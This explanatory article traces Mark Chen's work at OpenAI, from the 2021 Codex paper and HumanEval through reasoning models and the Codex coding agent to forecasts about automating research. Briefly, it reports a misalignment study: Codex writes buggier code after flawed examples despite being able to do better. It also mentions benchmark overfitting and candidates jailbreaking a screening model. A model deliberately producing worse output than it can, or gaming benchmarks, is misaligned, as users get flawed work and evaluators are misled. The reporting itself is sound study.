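# Mark Chen on AI coding agents and the future of software engineering

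## Who is Mark Chen, and what did the 2021 Codex model show?

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the first-named author of the 2021 paper on Codex, an early language model for writing code. Chen studied mathematics with computer science at MIT and started programming only near the end of college, when a roommate persuaded Chen to try it. Chen then interned at the trading firm Jane Street and worked as a quantitative trader for five or six years, a path Chen described to Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, in Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*. Chen joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. According to MIT Technology Review's *Mark Chen*, a short speaker biography, Chen led the development of Codex, as well as the team that created the image generator DALL·E and the team that enabled GPT-4 to take images as input.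 In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Chen's expanded role as chief research officer in the company's *Leadership updates* (2025). The role included tying research and product development closely together.

Chen may have led the Codex project, but Codex was not one person's invention. The paper has 58 authors and marks six of them as equal contributors: Chen, Jerry Tworek, Heewoo Jun, Qiming Yuan, Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto and Jared Kaplan. The 2021 model is also easy to confuse with the coding agent that OpenAI named Codex in 2025. The agent takes on whole software tasks, while the 2021 model did something much narrower.

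### How the model worked

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. GPT-3, OpenAI's general model of 2020, could already write simple programs from a description without being trained specifically to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked how much better the same kind of model would write programs if it were trained on a large amount of code.

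In May 2020 they collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. They then trained GPT models further on this code for 100 billion tokens. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They expected a model already trained on English text to end up better at following English instructions, and were surprised that a model trained on code from scratch did as well. Starting from GPT only made training converge faster, so they kept doing it.

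For each task, the researchers gave Codex the first lines of a Python function, which contained its name, its inputs, and a docstring (a plain-English description of what the function should do, often with an example or two). Codex continued the text by writing the function's body, and the researchers cut the output off where the model began something new, such as a second function. They then ran the function against unit tests, which feed in an input and compare the output with the right answer, and counted it as correct only if it passed every test. Because nobody had read the code beforehand, they ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a harmful program could not reach the rest of the network.

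Chen and colleagues tested Codex's programs by running them, whereas researchers had mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, using scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. But two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, and a single wrong character can break a program that looks nearly perfect. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's output, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

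They also needed problems that Codex had not seen. GitHub contains many solutions to published exercises (more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone), so the team wrote 164 new Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and released them as a benchmark called HumanEval. The problems are short, and the harder ones resemble simple interview questions, but the largest Codex's success rate varied widely between them. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts when asked to add one to every number in a list, 17% when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.5% when asked for a function to undo a simple scrambling of a string in groups of three characters.

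### The scores

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. When the researchers gave Codex 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests, the figure rose to 70.2%. The paper's detailed results, some of which follow, list that last figure as 72.3%.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
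|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (largest free version) | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Tabnine was a leading autocomplete product of the time. GPT-J was an openly available model, and about 8% of its training text was GitHub code. A Codex model one-twentieth the size of GPT-J did better, so for this task the choice of training text could make up for a large difference in size.

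More targeted training improved the results again. The team collected about 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-practice sites, and about 40,000 more from open-source projects by recording the inputs and outputs of real functions during testing. Codex-S, a version trained further on these problems, solved 37.7% of HumanEval on the first attempt. Codex did much worse on APPS, a harder benchmark built from coding-contest problems that requires whole programs. In a single attempt, it solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level problems.

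### What pass@k measures

The measure behind these scores is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem passes its tests. The obvious way to find it is to generate k programs and look, but the result then depends a good deal on luck. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

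which they averaged over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The bottom of the fraction therefore counts every possible handful of k programs, and the top counts the handfuls that contain nothing but failures. The fraction is the chance of drawing a handful with no working program in it, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of drawing at least one that works.

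Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a problem and c = 3 of them are correct. For k = 1, seven of the ten possible picks fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@5 from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵ or about 0.83, gives a result that is too low on average. That method in effect puts each program back into the pool before the next pick, so the same failure can be picked twice.

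The arithmetic also explains how 28.8% can become 70.2% with 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, Codex is almost certain to solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts if it solves it 17% of the time, and it has roughly a 39% chance of solving even the 0.5% problem. If every problem had been of average difficulty, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Codex hardly ever produced a working program for the 30% or so that remained.

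A high pass@100 is of little use to a programmer, though, without a way to find the program that works. The measure relies on existing tests to identify it, but someone halfway through writing a function usually has no tests for it yet. Reading a hundred candidates, most of them wrong and many of them plausible, would take longer than writing the function.

This mattered in practice because the obvious use for such a model was autocomplete, and an autocomplete tool has to choose one suggestion, or at most a few. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, ran on a separate production version of Codex. It opened as a technical preview in June 2021 and to the general public a year later, according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026).

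So Chen and colleagues tried choosing without tests. Their best method was to pick the program whose tokens had the highest average probability according to the model itself. With Codex-S, one random attempt solved 37.7% of the problems, the top-ranked of 100 attempts solved 44.5%, and using the tests to choose among the 100 solved 77.5%. The model's own ranking captured about a sixth of the available gain. Even a few tests worked far better. APPS problems come with three worked examples, and when the team generated 1,000 programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples, the success rate of a single pick on the introductory problems rose from about 4% to 23%. In 2021 Codex only wrote the programs, and the researchers' own software ran them and discarded the failures.

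Michels and colleagues report that leading models now score 95% or more on HumanEval, and that most of their remaining errors come from flaws in the problems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark, by which they mean one where the best models score close to the maximum and differ by no more than chance would explain. With only 164 problems, HumanEval saturates quickly. A model at 95% misses about eight problems, and by the ordinary formula for sampling error its score is statistically indistinguishable from that of a model at 98%. A high score still shows that a model can write a short function from a complete description, but it cannot show which of two current models is the better programmer. HumanEval also never tested work from incomplete descriptions, which Michels and colleagues consider far more common.

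### Limits and misalignment

Chen and colleagues acknowledged Codex's weaknesses. It had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer reads in a career, but they still expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex.

Codex had particular trouble with long instructions. To measure this, the team wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and combined them into increasingly long descriptions. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, if a two-step task succeeded half the time, a five-step one would succeed between 2% and 6% of the time. A programmer who can chain two such steps can generally chain ten. Codex also mixed up which operation applied to which variable. When told to add 3 to *y*, subtract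 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of all four numbers, it changed *y* and *x*, left *w* unchanged, and returned the product of only two of the numbers.

Codex also wrote worse code when the code already in its prompt contained mistakes. The researchers put three solved examples before each problem. In one condition the examples were correct, and in the other they had subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one. Adding an instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions was wider in larger models.

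Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, which they distinguished from incompetence. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it produces something the user does not want even though it can produce what the user does want and can tell the two situations apart. Codex showed the first ability by writing better code after clean examples. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the team assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code, but did not test this. They attributed the misalignment to Codex's original training, since a model trained to continue text will continue bad code with more bad code, whatever its user would prefer. They also considered whether Codex did worse after buggy examples simply because such examples were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of buggy code. That judgement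 seems reasonable, though the experiment does not settle the question. They were more worried about the trend with model size, which suggested that scaling up alone would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

Chen and colleagues stressed the practical danger of over-reliance. Codex could suggest code that looked right but did something else, and novices would be the least likely to notice. The code could also be insecure. When the team asked for code to set up encryption, Codex often used settings that specialists regard as plainly unsafe. The team concluded that people had to review what the model wrote. They expected this to become harder as models improved, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

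### What the paper said about jobs

Chen and colleagues were cautious about employment in the 2021 paper, calling their economic analysis "highly preliminary". They thought Codex might make programmers somewhat more productive and software somewhat cheaper, but expected the effect to be limited because engineers "don't spend their full day writing code". Engineers also confer with colleagues, write design specifications and upgrade existing systems. They pointed out that official US statistics count programmers and software developers as separate occupations, and that developers, who do more of this other work, were better paid and faced stronger projected demand.

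A second limit would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. People would still have to state precisely what the program should do and check the result, so the labour cost of writing code would not fall to zero.

Beyond that, they did not predict the direction of the effect. More capable tools could displace some programmers and engineers, make their work more efficient, or create new jobs for people skilled at using the tools. Python programmers might be affected most, for better or worse, because Codex performed best in Python. The paper also warns that if people used such tools to produce more code of lower quality, they could spend the hours saved on writing on review and testing instead, creating an "illusion of increased efficiency".

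## How did code completion become delegated work, and how does Chen explain the change?

In *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), a July episode of the OpenAI Podcast, Chen explained the change by contrasting two requests programmers make: asking an editor to complete a function, and asking a model for a whole pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins a project. Programmers want a completion almost at once, but they can let a model work on a pull request in the background and return later for "something close to the best answer". Chen expected coding to move towards the second pattern, with people giving "a very high level description" and waiting longer for the result.

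The 2021 Codex, which never ran the code it wrote, could not have worked this way. A model that takes on a pull request has to find the relevant code in a large project, detect when its first attempt fails, and try something else. OpenAI trained its models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

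### Models that check their own code

The first result was o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes its training. Reinforcement learning made o1 better at breaking a problem into parts, correcting its own errors and changing approach when one failed. OpenAI's researchers also trained it to write and run code, so it could test and revise a program before answering. They measured o1 and related systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, using GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, as the baseline.

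| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi (o1 with more training on code) | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi with a hand-built selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

The selection method addressed the difficulty Chen and colleagues had in 2021 with finding the working program among many attempts. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The researchers' software ran them on test inputs that the model had generated, grouped the programs whose outputs matched, and ranked the groups to decide what to submit. The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. The method helped, since 50 random picks would have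 averaged 156. But when the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, which showed that o1-ioi had written much better programs than the ones the software selected.

For o3, the researchers used more reinforcement learning and dropped most of this machinery. When an answer is hard to check, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, then compares its output with the fast program's before submitting the fast one. Nobody designed that strategy. On the same Olympiad problems, o3 scored 396 points within the 50-submission limit. The researchers still generated about 1,000 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation, so o3 did not select its submissions entirely by itself. Even so, it did much of the checking that separate software had done in 2021.

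### Why contest skill was not enough

A contest problem comes with a complete description, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards. Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train the Codex agent's model, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* that OpenAI's reasoning models did very well in contests but weren't "that good at producing mergeable code", meaning code that a team would accept into its project. Some of the skill carried over. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software. But that benchmark uses tests to decide whether a fix works, and a fix can pass them even if it is badly written or includes many unrelated changes that the reviewer has to read.

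Alexander Embiricos, the agent's product lead, compared the earlier models to a brilliant new graduate who wins programming contests but has never worked on a team. The extra training was meant to supply something like the first three years of job experience. The model had to learn to match the style of existing code, test its changes properly, show that it had tested them, and describe them clearly to a reviewer.

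Reinforcement learning needs a place to attempt tasks and a way to score the attempts. Contests offer both, but an ordinary company's code may offer neither. When Wang and Embiricos considered using the code of Embiricos's former startup as a training environment, Wang asked where the unit tests were, because the agent uses them to check its work, but the code had none. The team therefore had to build realistic environments in which the agent could install a project's dependencies, run the project and get a useful result. According to Every's *Vibe Check*, a review of the agent, the training included clean and messy codebases.

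In OpenAI's launch video, *Future of Software Engineering with Codex*, team members said they scored the whole cycle from writing code to running tests, and checked the code's style as well as whether it worked. They also ran the finished product on the same infrastructure they had used for training. The agent would therefore work with familiar tools, even if a user's project was unlike anything in the training data.

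### One bug, from report to pull request

OpenAI released the agent as a research preview on 16 May 2025. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 trained further on real software tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says tasks usually take between one and 30 minutes.

The launch video follows one task. A user had reported that the command for displaying changes in Codex CLI, a related tool that runs in a programmer's terminal, failed when a file's name contained special characters. The presenters gave the agent this report and a copy of the project in its own container, an isolated computing environment in the cloud. The container had no internet access (OpenAI made access optional a few weeks later), so the agent could use only the project and whatever its owners had installed beforehand.

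The agent began with AGENTS.md, a file in which a project's owners can explain how the code is organised, which tests to run and which conventions to follow. It then wrote a short script that created a file with an awkward name, ran the command, and confirmed the bug. It found the cause, changed the code and wrote a new test for the bug. It then ran the test and a linter, which checks code for style problems and common mistakes. If a test fails, the agent can revise the code and run the test again. The agent saved the change and returned a summary with links to the relevant lines of code and to the logs of the commands it had run. The presenter looked over the change and the passing test, and said the next step would be to turn the change into a pull request.

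One of the presenters estimated that the same fix would have taken at least 30 minutes by hand, and perhaps hours. But OpenAI chose the example, and its own team had carefully prepared the project. Another task in the video ended with a failed test, apparently because the container lacked a package. The agent reported the failure, and the presenter suggested rerunning the tests on an ordinary computer.

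The video also opens with a prediction, made by the host rather than Chen, that software engineering would look fundamentally different by the end of 2025. A colleague calls the host Greg, evidently Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

### What the programmer still did

The programmer decided what was worth doing, described it, set up the environment and judged the result. OpenAI told users it was still essential to review and validate all of the agent's code. Embiricos described software work to Sequoia Capital as a loop of ideas, design, planning, implementation, testing, deployment and maintenance. The agent was good at implementation and testing. Embiricos recalled, without being sure of the figure, that engineers spend about 35% of their time coding, which fits the 2021 paper's point that they also do much other work.

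Delegation made it harder to describe the task. An autocomplete tool only has to predict what a programmer wants next, but someone handing over half an hour of work may not yet know exactly what they want. Wang recommended asking the agent for a plan and correcting the plan before letting it write code. This was especially important because users of the first version could not redirect the agent once it had started. Sometimes it worked for 30 minutes and then reported that it did not have enough time.

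Engineers also had more code to review. In the early hours of launch day, an engineer who could not fix a broken animation gave Codex the same description four times, and only the fourth attempt worked. This is pass@k with a person checking the attempts instead of tests. Embiricos said that OpenAI's engineers often started a task several times and chose their favourite version, and admitted not knowing how code review would cope with the extra code. The agent's logs make it easier to see whether a test passed, but they can't show whether it was the right test. Wang pointed out that correctness often depends on context that nobody gave the agent.

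In the July podcast, Chen and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, discussed how OpenAI used the agent internally. Engineers gave it tests to write, and some started Codex tasks for jobs they would otherwise have put on a to-do list. A separate workflow examined logged errors and alerted people on Slack. One of the two hoped that each engineer might become ten times as productive. Power users were described in the podcast as generating hundreds of pull requests a day, whereas Wang had told Sequoia Capital in June that the top users were doing ten or more. The figures may count different things, since an engineer can generate many versions of a change and keep only one. Even at OpenAI, busy engineers took longer to change their habits than their colleagues had expected.

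### GPT-5 and the problem of thinking time

Before August 2025, OpenAI had one series of models that answered immediately and another that reasoned first, and users had to choose between them. GPT-5 combined the two. Chen told interviewer Matthew Berman that this was harder than it sounds, because the company first had to make its reasoning models much faster and more reliable. GPT-5 was also trained partly on synthetic data, which is generated by models, and Chen named code as one of the areas OpenAI had emphasised. His own checks of a new model included asking it to build a user interface or a physical simulation, such as balls bouncing inside a hexagon. The result quickly shows whether the code works and the display looks good.

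In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of its general model GPT-5 for coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) says the model's training included building projects from scratch, debugging, reviewing code, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). One refactoring task in the company's tests came from a real change to 232 files.

Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the new model in a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). They said the Codex team's job was to make the "raw intelligence" of the reasoning models useful for real code, which is messy. This included specifying qualities that programmers care about but seldom write down, such as style and how proactive or lazy the model should be.

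These qualities need to be specified because tests often cannot check for them. If a programmer asks for a fix to one function, a lazy model might patch the reported case and leave a related one broken, while an overly proactive model might also rewrite three neighbouring functions. Both could pass the existing tests. The right amount of initiative also depends on the project, because an addition that is welcome in a prototype may be a nuisance in a system that thousands of people rely on. Chen and Turley had made a similar point in the podcast when they discussed users' different preferences over comments, style and unrequested work. The problem also resembles the misalignment that Chen and colleagues described in 2021.

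The other difficulty was thinking time. According to the a16z interview, the previous Codex models spent too long on easy problems and not long enough on the hardest ones. A reasoning model thinks by generating tokens, and the user has to wait for them. Another thousand tokens spent on renaming a variable will probably add only delay, but stopping early when reorganising a large program may leave mistakes that another round of tests would have caught. The team therefore aimed to answer easy requests faster and spend longer on hard ones, taking into account how long programmers are willing to wait.

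OpenAI measured the change on its own employees' requests. In the 10% of turns where the models generated the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer than GPT-5, or about 63 for every 1,000 that GPT-5 used. In the top 10%, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. In trials, it worked on some large tasks for more than seven hours without help. GPT-5-Codex therefore varied its effort much more than GPT-5 did, but the figures don't show that it always matched its effort to the difficulty of the task, because OpenAI sorted the turns by tokens. A hard task that the model abandoned early would also count as a short turn.

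GPT-5-Codex could also review code. By September 2025 Codex was reviewing most of OpenAI's pull requests, though the company still advised customers to keep human reviewers. By early 2026, according to Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, the team also had an automation that looked through a developer's recent pull requests and fixed bugs before anyone noticed them. The interview behind that article identified code review as the next bottleneck. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which applies the same kind of delegation to tasks outside programming, and kept Codex as its dedicated coding agent.

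## How much engineering and research work does Chen expect AI to do?

Chen has said more about automating research than about automating engineering, and in the statements below he doesn't say what percentage of engineering AI will take over, or when. The dates for research come from OpenAI, which said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined research tasks and hoped to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as the Engadget journalist Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

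Mark Chen's own remarks come from several interviews. His conversation with Rene Haas for Arm evidently dates from the spring or summer of 2025, since both speakers treat o3 as a current model. a16z interviewed Chen and Jakub Pachocki together in September 2025. The podcast Core Memory released *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that December, and Latent Space released *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) on 25 June 2026.

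| Interview | What Chen said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 2025 | AI will make professionals two or three times as productive | Forecast |
| Arm, 2025 | People will be able to ship an app without learning to code, if developers get coding models right | Conditional forecast |
| a16z, September 2025 | OpenAI's big research target is an automated researcher (joint interview) | Company target |
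| a16z, September 2025 | Some high-school students already code by description as a matter of course, and research will "hopefully" follow | Observation and hope |
| Core Memory, December 2025 | People and AI together will do "something amazing" in frontier research | Forecast |
| Latent Space, June 2026 | Agents now do long, meaningful pieces of work in many professions | Observation |
| Latent Space, June 2026 | OpenAI wants models that can do "self-sustained research" | Company target |
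| Latent Space, June 2026 | Only a small window remains for big new research bets before models supply more of the innovations | Forecast |

The a16z transcript attributes both guests' answers to Chen. The remark about high-school students is very probably Chen's, because the speaker says the Go program AlphaGo led him to enter the field, as Chen does in other interviews.

### Engineering

Haas asked whether the world would need more coders or fewer in five years. Chen did not choose, but said that people want many services they cannot get today, that more productive professionals would bring the cost down, and that there might be demand at the lower price, though this could vary between industries. The number of jobs would then depend on how much demand grows. If each programmer produces three times as much, employers need the same number of programmers only if customers want three times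 as much software. If demand only doubles, a third of the jobs disappear. Chen did not estimate the unmet demand, so this answer, like the 2021 paper, leaves open whether the number of jobs would rise or fall.

In OpenAI's July 2025 podcast, Nick Turley expected people to have an intelligence in their pocket that could serve as their software engineer.

As an example, Chen told Haas that someone might ask for an app that connects riders to drivers, and the model would think for a long time, make the app robust and deploy it. Nobody would have to write code, but the request doesn't mention how to set fares or what happens when a driver cancels. The customer could settle these questions, which is the kind of careful specification that the 2021 paper predicted would remain human work. Otherwise the model would settle them, and the customer might not find out what it chose until passengers complained.

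A guest who was probably Pachocki told a16z that he had long avoided programming tools and used little more than Vim, a plain text editor, until GPT-5 could reorganise code across 30 files in about 15 minutes, "pretty much perfectly". He said the tools were in an "uncanny valley", too useful to refuse but still not as good as a coworker, and that OpenAI's priority was to get out of it. When the interviewer asked how much code AI was writing, neither guest gave a figure.

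Nine months later, Chen told Latent Space that many people had woken up at the start of 2026 to find agents working in their profession. That description is stronger than the one in September, but it still includes no estimate of how much of the work the agents were doing.

### From vibe coding to vibe researching

Vibe coding means describing the software one wants and letting AI write the code. The high-school students in the a16z interview told Chen that this was now the default way to code. They might occasionally write a program from scratch, for completeness, but found it strange that anyone would do so routinely. Chen then said he hoped the future would be "vibe researching". By analogy, a researcher would describe a question, and an agent would design the experiments, write and run the code, and report the results.

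A conversation with a few teenagers is weak evidence about how most people program, let alone how they will do research. Research is also harder to delegate to AI, for several reasons discussed in the same interview.

One limit is how long models can reason, which the guests put at about one to five hours in September 2025. They said OpenAI was trying to extend this by improving long-range planning and memory. The interviewer worried that a model taking ten steps was less likely to get the tenth one right. That worry is justified if the model never corrects its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps correctly about 60% of the time and a hundred steps less than 1% of the time. One guest replied that a reasoning model can see that an approach has failed and try another. If the same model caught and repaired 98% of its mistakes, it would complete a hundred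 steps about 90% of the time.

But errors in research are often hard to notice. Someone who vibe-codes an app can open it and see whether it works without understanding the code, but a researcher doesn't know the right answer in advance. One of the guests said that silly software bugs had sometimes gone unnoticed for months and invalidated every experiment run in that time. An agent that wrote both the experiment and the report could make the same kind of mistake, and the report might still read well. For vibe researching to work, agents would have to be good at finding errors in their own results, or people would have to check the work much more than the students check their apps.

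The agent would also need to choose good research questions. Chen told Haas that models answer the tasks they are given, but ideally they would propose tasks themselves and have some taste about which problems are hard and solvable. Chen was fairly optimistic that this could change. Models probably already have some sense of what people find interesting, and Chen suspects that more of invention is interpolation than people think. For example, many good results in mathematics come from a geometer and an algebraist connecting patterns from their fields. If that is right, a model trained widely on both fields has an advantage.

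Agents could take over some research before any of this is solved, because much of the work in an AI lab is engineering. Chen told Core Memory that a lab that ranks research above engineering has "already lost the game". Building a large model depends on many small gains, such as speeding up kernels (the low-level routines that run on its chips) and getting the numerical details right. Coding agents can do work like this without original ideas about AI.

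### What contests can predict

Chen cites programming contests as one of his main reasons for thinking that models can invent things. He took up the contests after college to keep in touch with friends, later wrote problems for the USA Computing Olympiad, and now helps coach the US team.

While OpenAI was developing its reasoning models, its researchers tracked how the models did in contests. Chen told Core Memory it was a shock to walk into a meeting and see that the models had passed Chen's level. Pachocki was "still a bit smug", but within a month or two the models had passed Pachocki too. In the a16z interview, Chen compared the experience to Lee Sedol's. Lee, a Go champion, lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. Chen said only some of Lee's feelings were familiar, which seems right, since Go was Lee's profession, while contests were only a hobby for Chen. Chen also joked to Core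 Memory that the models might be a way to get revenge on the programmers who had always been better.

This progress matters for research, according to the a16z interview, because contest results are "real world markers for success in future research", for models as well as people. The reasoning is that contests test whether someone can come up with new ideas within fixed limits, and that many of the world's best researchers did very well in them.

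Chen's interview with Haas supports the first premise. Good contest problems are "anti-pattern", meaning they do not fit any known technique, because otherwise all the contestants would know how to solve them. A puzzle Chen gives to new models shows what such a problem can be like. The solver must produce a random number from 1 to 42, with every number equally likely, using only generators that pick a random number from 1 up to some prime below 42. The solver should call the generators as few times as possible on average.

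A standard approach is to call the 41-generator twice. This gives 1,681 equally likely pairs, enough to assign 40 to each of the 42 numbers, with one pair left over that means starting again. The average is just over two calls. But there is a way to need exactly two every time:

- Call the 41-generator once.
- For 21 of its results, call the 2-generator next. For another 14, call the 3-generator, and for the last 6, call the 7-generator.
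- Each group then contains 42 pairs (21 × 2, 14 × 3 and 6 × 7), so each number gets one pair from each group.

Every number comes up with probability 1/41 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7), which is 1/42. One call is never enough, because each of its results is more likely than 1/42. In December 2025, Chen said models came close to the best solution but none had quite found it.

So contests do test invention, but under unusually favorable conditions, because contestants know that a solution exists and that someone can find it in a few hours. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, for instance, students have five hours a day for three problems. One of the a16z guests pointed out that researchers don't know whether what they are trying will work.

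The premise about successful researchers is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the guests drew. Even if many top researchers were good at contests, few good contestants may become top researchers. Suppose half of the 100 best researchers had won medals, and 5,000 people had won one. A medallist would then have a 1% chance of being among the 100, which is far higher than a random person's chance but still low.

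The argument also assumes that the pattern holds for models, which is its weakest point. A person who does well in contests has usually practised for years and brings other abilities to a research job. The a16z guests named abilities such as persistence, readiness to fail, honesty about whether an idea is working, and managing one's emotions over a long period. A model may score well without having them. The guests also said that reinforcement learning can make a model an expert in one domain, and that its excellent results there don't show as much about how it would do on other tasks. Chen has also warned about "benchmaxing", or training so heavily on problems like those in a benchmark that the score no longer reflects general ability.

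As a coach, Chen saw models solve one unusual Olympiad problem fairly easily, after expecting them not to solve it at all. This made Chen optimistic, since people and AI with different strengths should work well together. But those differences also mean that a model with a champion's score may lack the champion's other skills. By June 2026, people at OpenAI were joking about this. A researcher told Pachocki that it felt like having an army of really dumb gold medallists, and Pachocki replied that managing people already felt like that.

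Still, the models went on to make discoveries. The a16z guests said that mathematicians and physicists had used GPT-5 to find new mathematics that was modest but not trivial. Chen told Core Memory about a physicist who found earlier models cute but not very useful, and then gave GPT-5 Pro the problem from a recent paper. The model thought for 30 minutes and "just got it". By June 2026, Chen said that it was no longer a surprise when models discovered new theorems. In mathematics and the hard sciences, contest results were therefore a better sign of future discoveries than the argument alone would justify. Chen told Latent Space that progress had been fastest in these fields because reinforcement learning works best where there is a definite right answer, and struggles in fields such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely.

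### Can models learn to handle open-ended problems?

The a16z interviewers asked whether progress would extend to work without a clear right or wrong. One guest replied that, over months or years, the difference between well-defined and open-ended problems becomes much smaller. The guest's example was proving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The goal is well defined, but anyone attempting it has to decide which fields of mathematics might help, whether to look to physics for ideas, and what programme of work to develop. Even reducing a language model's prediction error on a fixed dataset becomes open-ended, because researchers have to ask whether they are working on the right questions.

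This is a good reply to the claim that models trained on checkable problems can only learn narrow skills. A long enough proof requires exploration and planning, and a model could learn both from it. But only the methods of finding a proof are open-ended. Everyone agrees on what counts as success, and a mathematician or a computer can check the final proof. Someone deciding whether a new research direction is worth two years, or whether a program should have a feature at all, has no such check. So the reply gives a reason to expect models to get better at working out how to reach a goal, but much less reason to expect them to choose the goal well.

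### What researchers still decide

At OpenAI, Chen and Pachocki make many of these choices themselves. Every one to two months, they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them to determine how much computing power each gets. Chen told Core Memory that the hardest part is telling people that the company cannot fund their project. By June 2026, the two were concentrating computing power on about three to five large bets from each research division and giving managers a pool of it to use as they liked. They also guide the development of evaluations, the tests researchers use to see whether a model has gained an ability. Codex has already changed this work by letting one person put together a high-quality evaluation very quickly.

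It is less clear how long researchers will be the main source of ideas. Chen told Haas in 2025 that the field was short of researchers and ideas, and that it would be "phenomenal" if models could help automate idea generation. According to the published summary of the June 2026 interview, Chen expects models eventually to do research end to end, which would make people more valuable for their ideas. But he also said in the interview that models would soon come up with more of the innovations on their own. If both forecasts are right, models will start to take over the work of having ideas soon after it becomes the most valuable part of a researcher's job.

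Chen's view of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, is also unsettled. In June Chen called it "a little bit overrated" and said people can develop it by reproducing the results of papers they admire. Later in the same conversation, Chen said what sets researchers apart is how often they are pointed in the right direction, which is roughly what taste means. If replication is the best way to learn taste, models may be able to learn it too, because they can compare their results with known ones.

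Chen has considered letting a model help decide whom to hire. Models can now answer many traditional interview questions, so Chen suggested to Core Memory that candidates might instead talk to a special version of ChatGPT and try to convince it that they belong at OpenAI. People would read the transcripts, partly to check that no candidate had succeeded by jailbreaking the model.

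## Does the evidence support these claims, and how have they been received?

Chen told Rene Haas in 2025 that AI would make professionals two or three times as productive. Since then, OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, and outside groups have measured how AI affects the output of programmers and AI labs. The figures in OpenAI's reports come from the company rather than from Chen.

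### Running time is not output

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so this comes to 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. This is possible because one researcher can run several agents at once, and those agents can start others. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the researchers' working time.

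OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced, but Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work. If a researcher gives four agents the same bug and keeps one fix, the running time is four times as long, but there is still only one fix. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach also adds six hours to the total.

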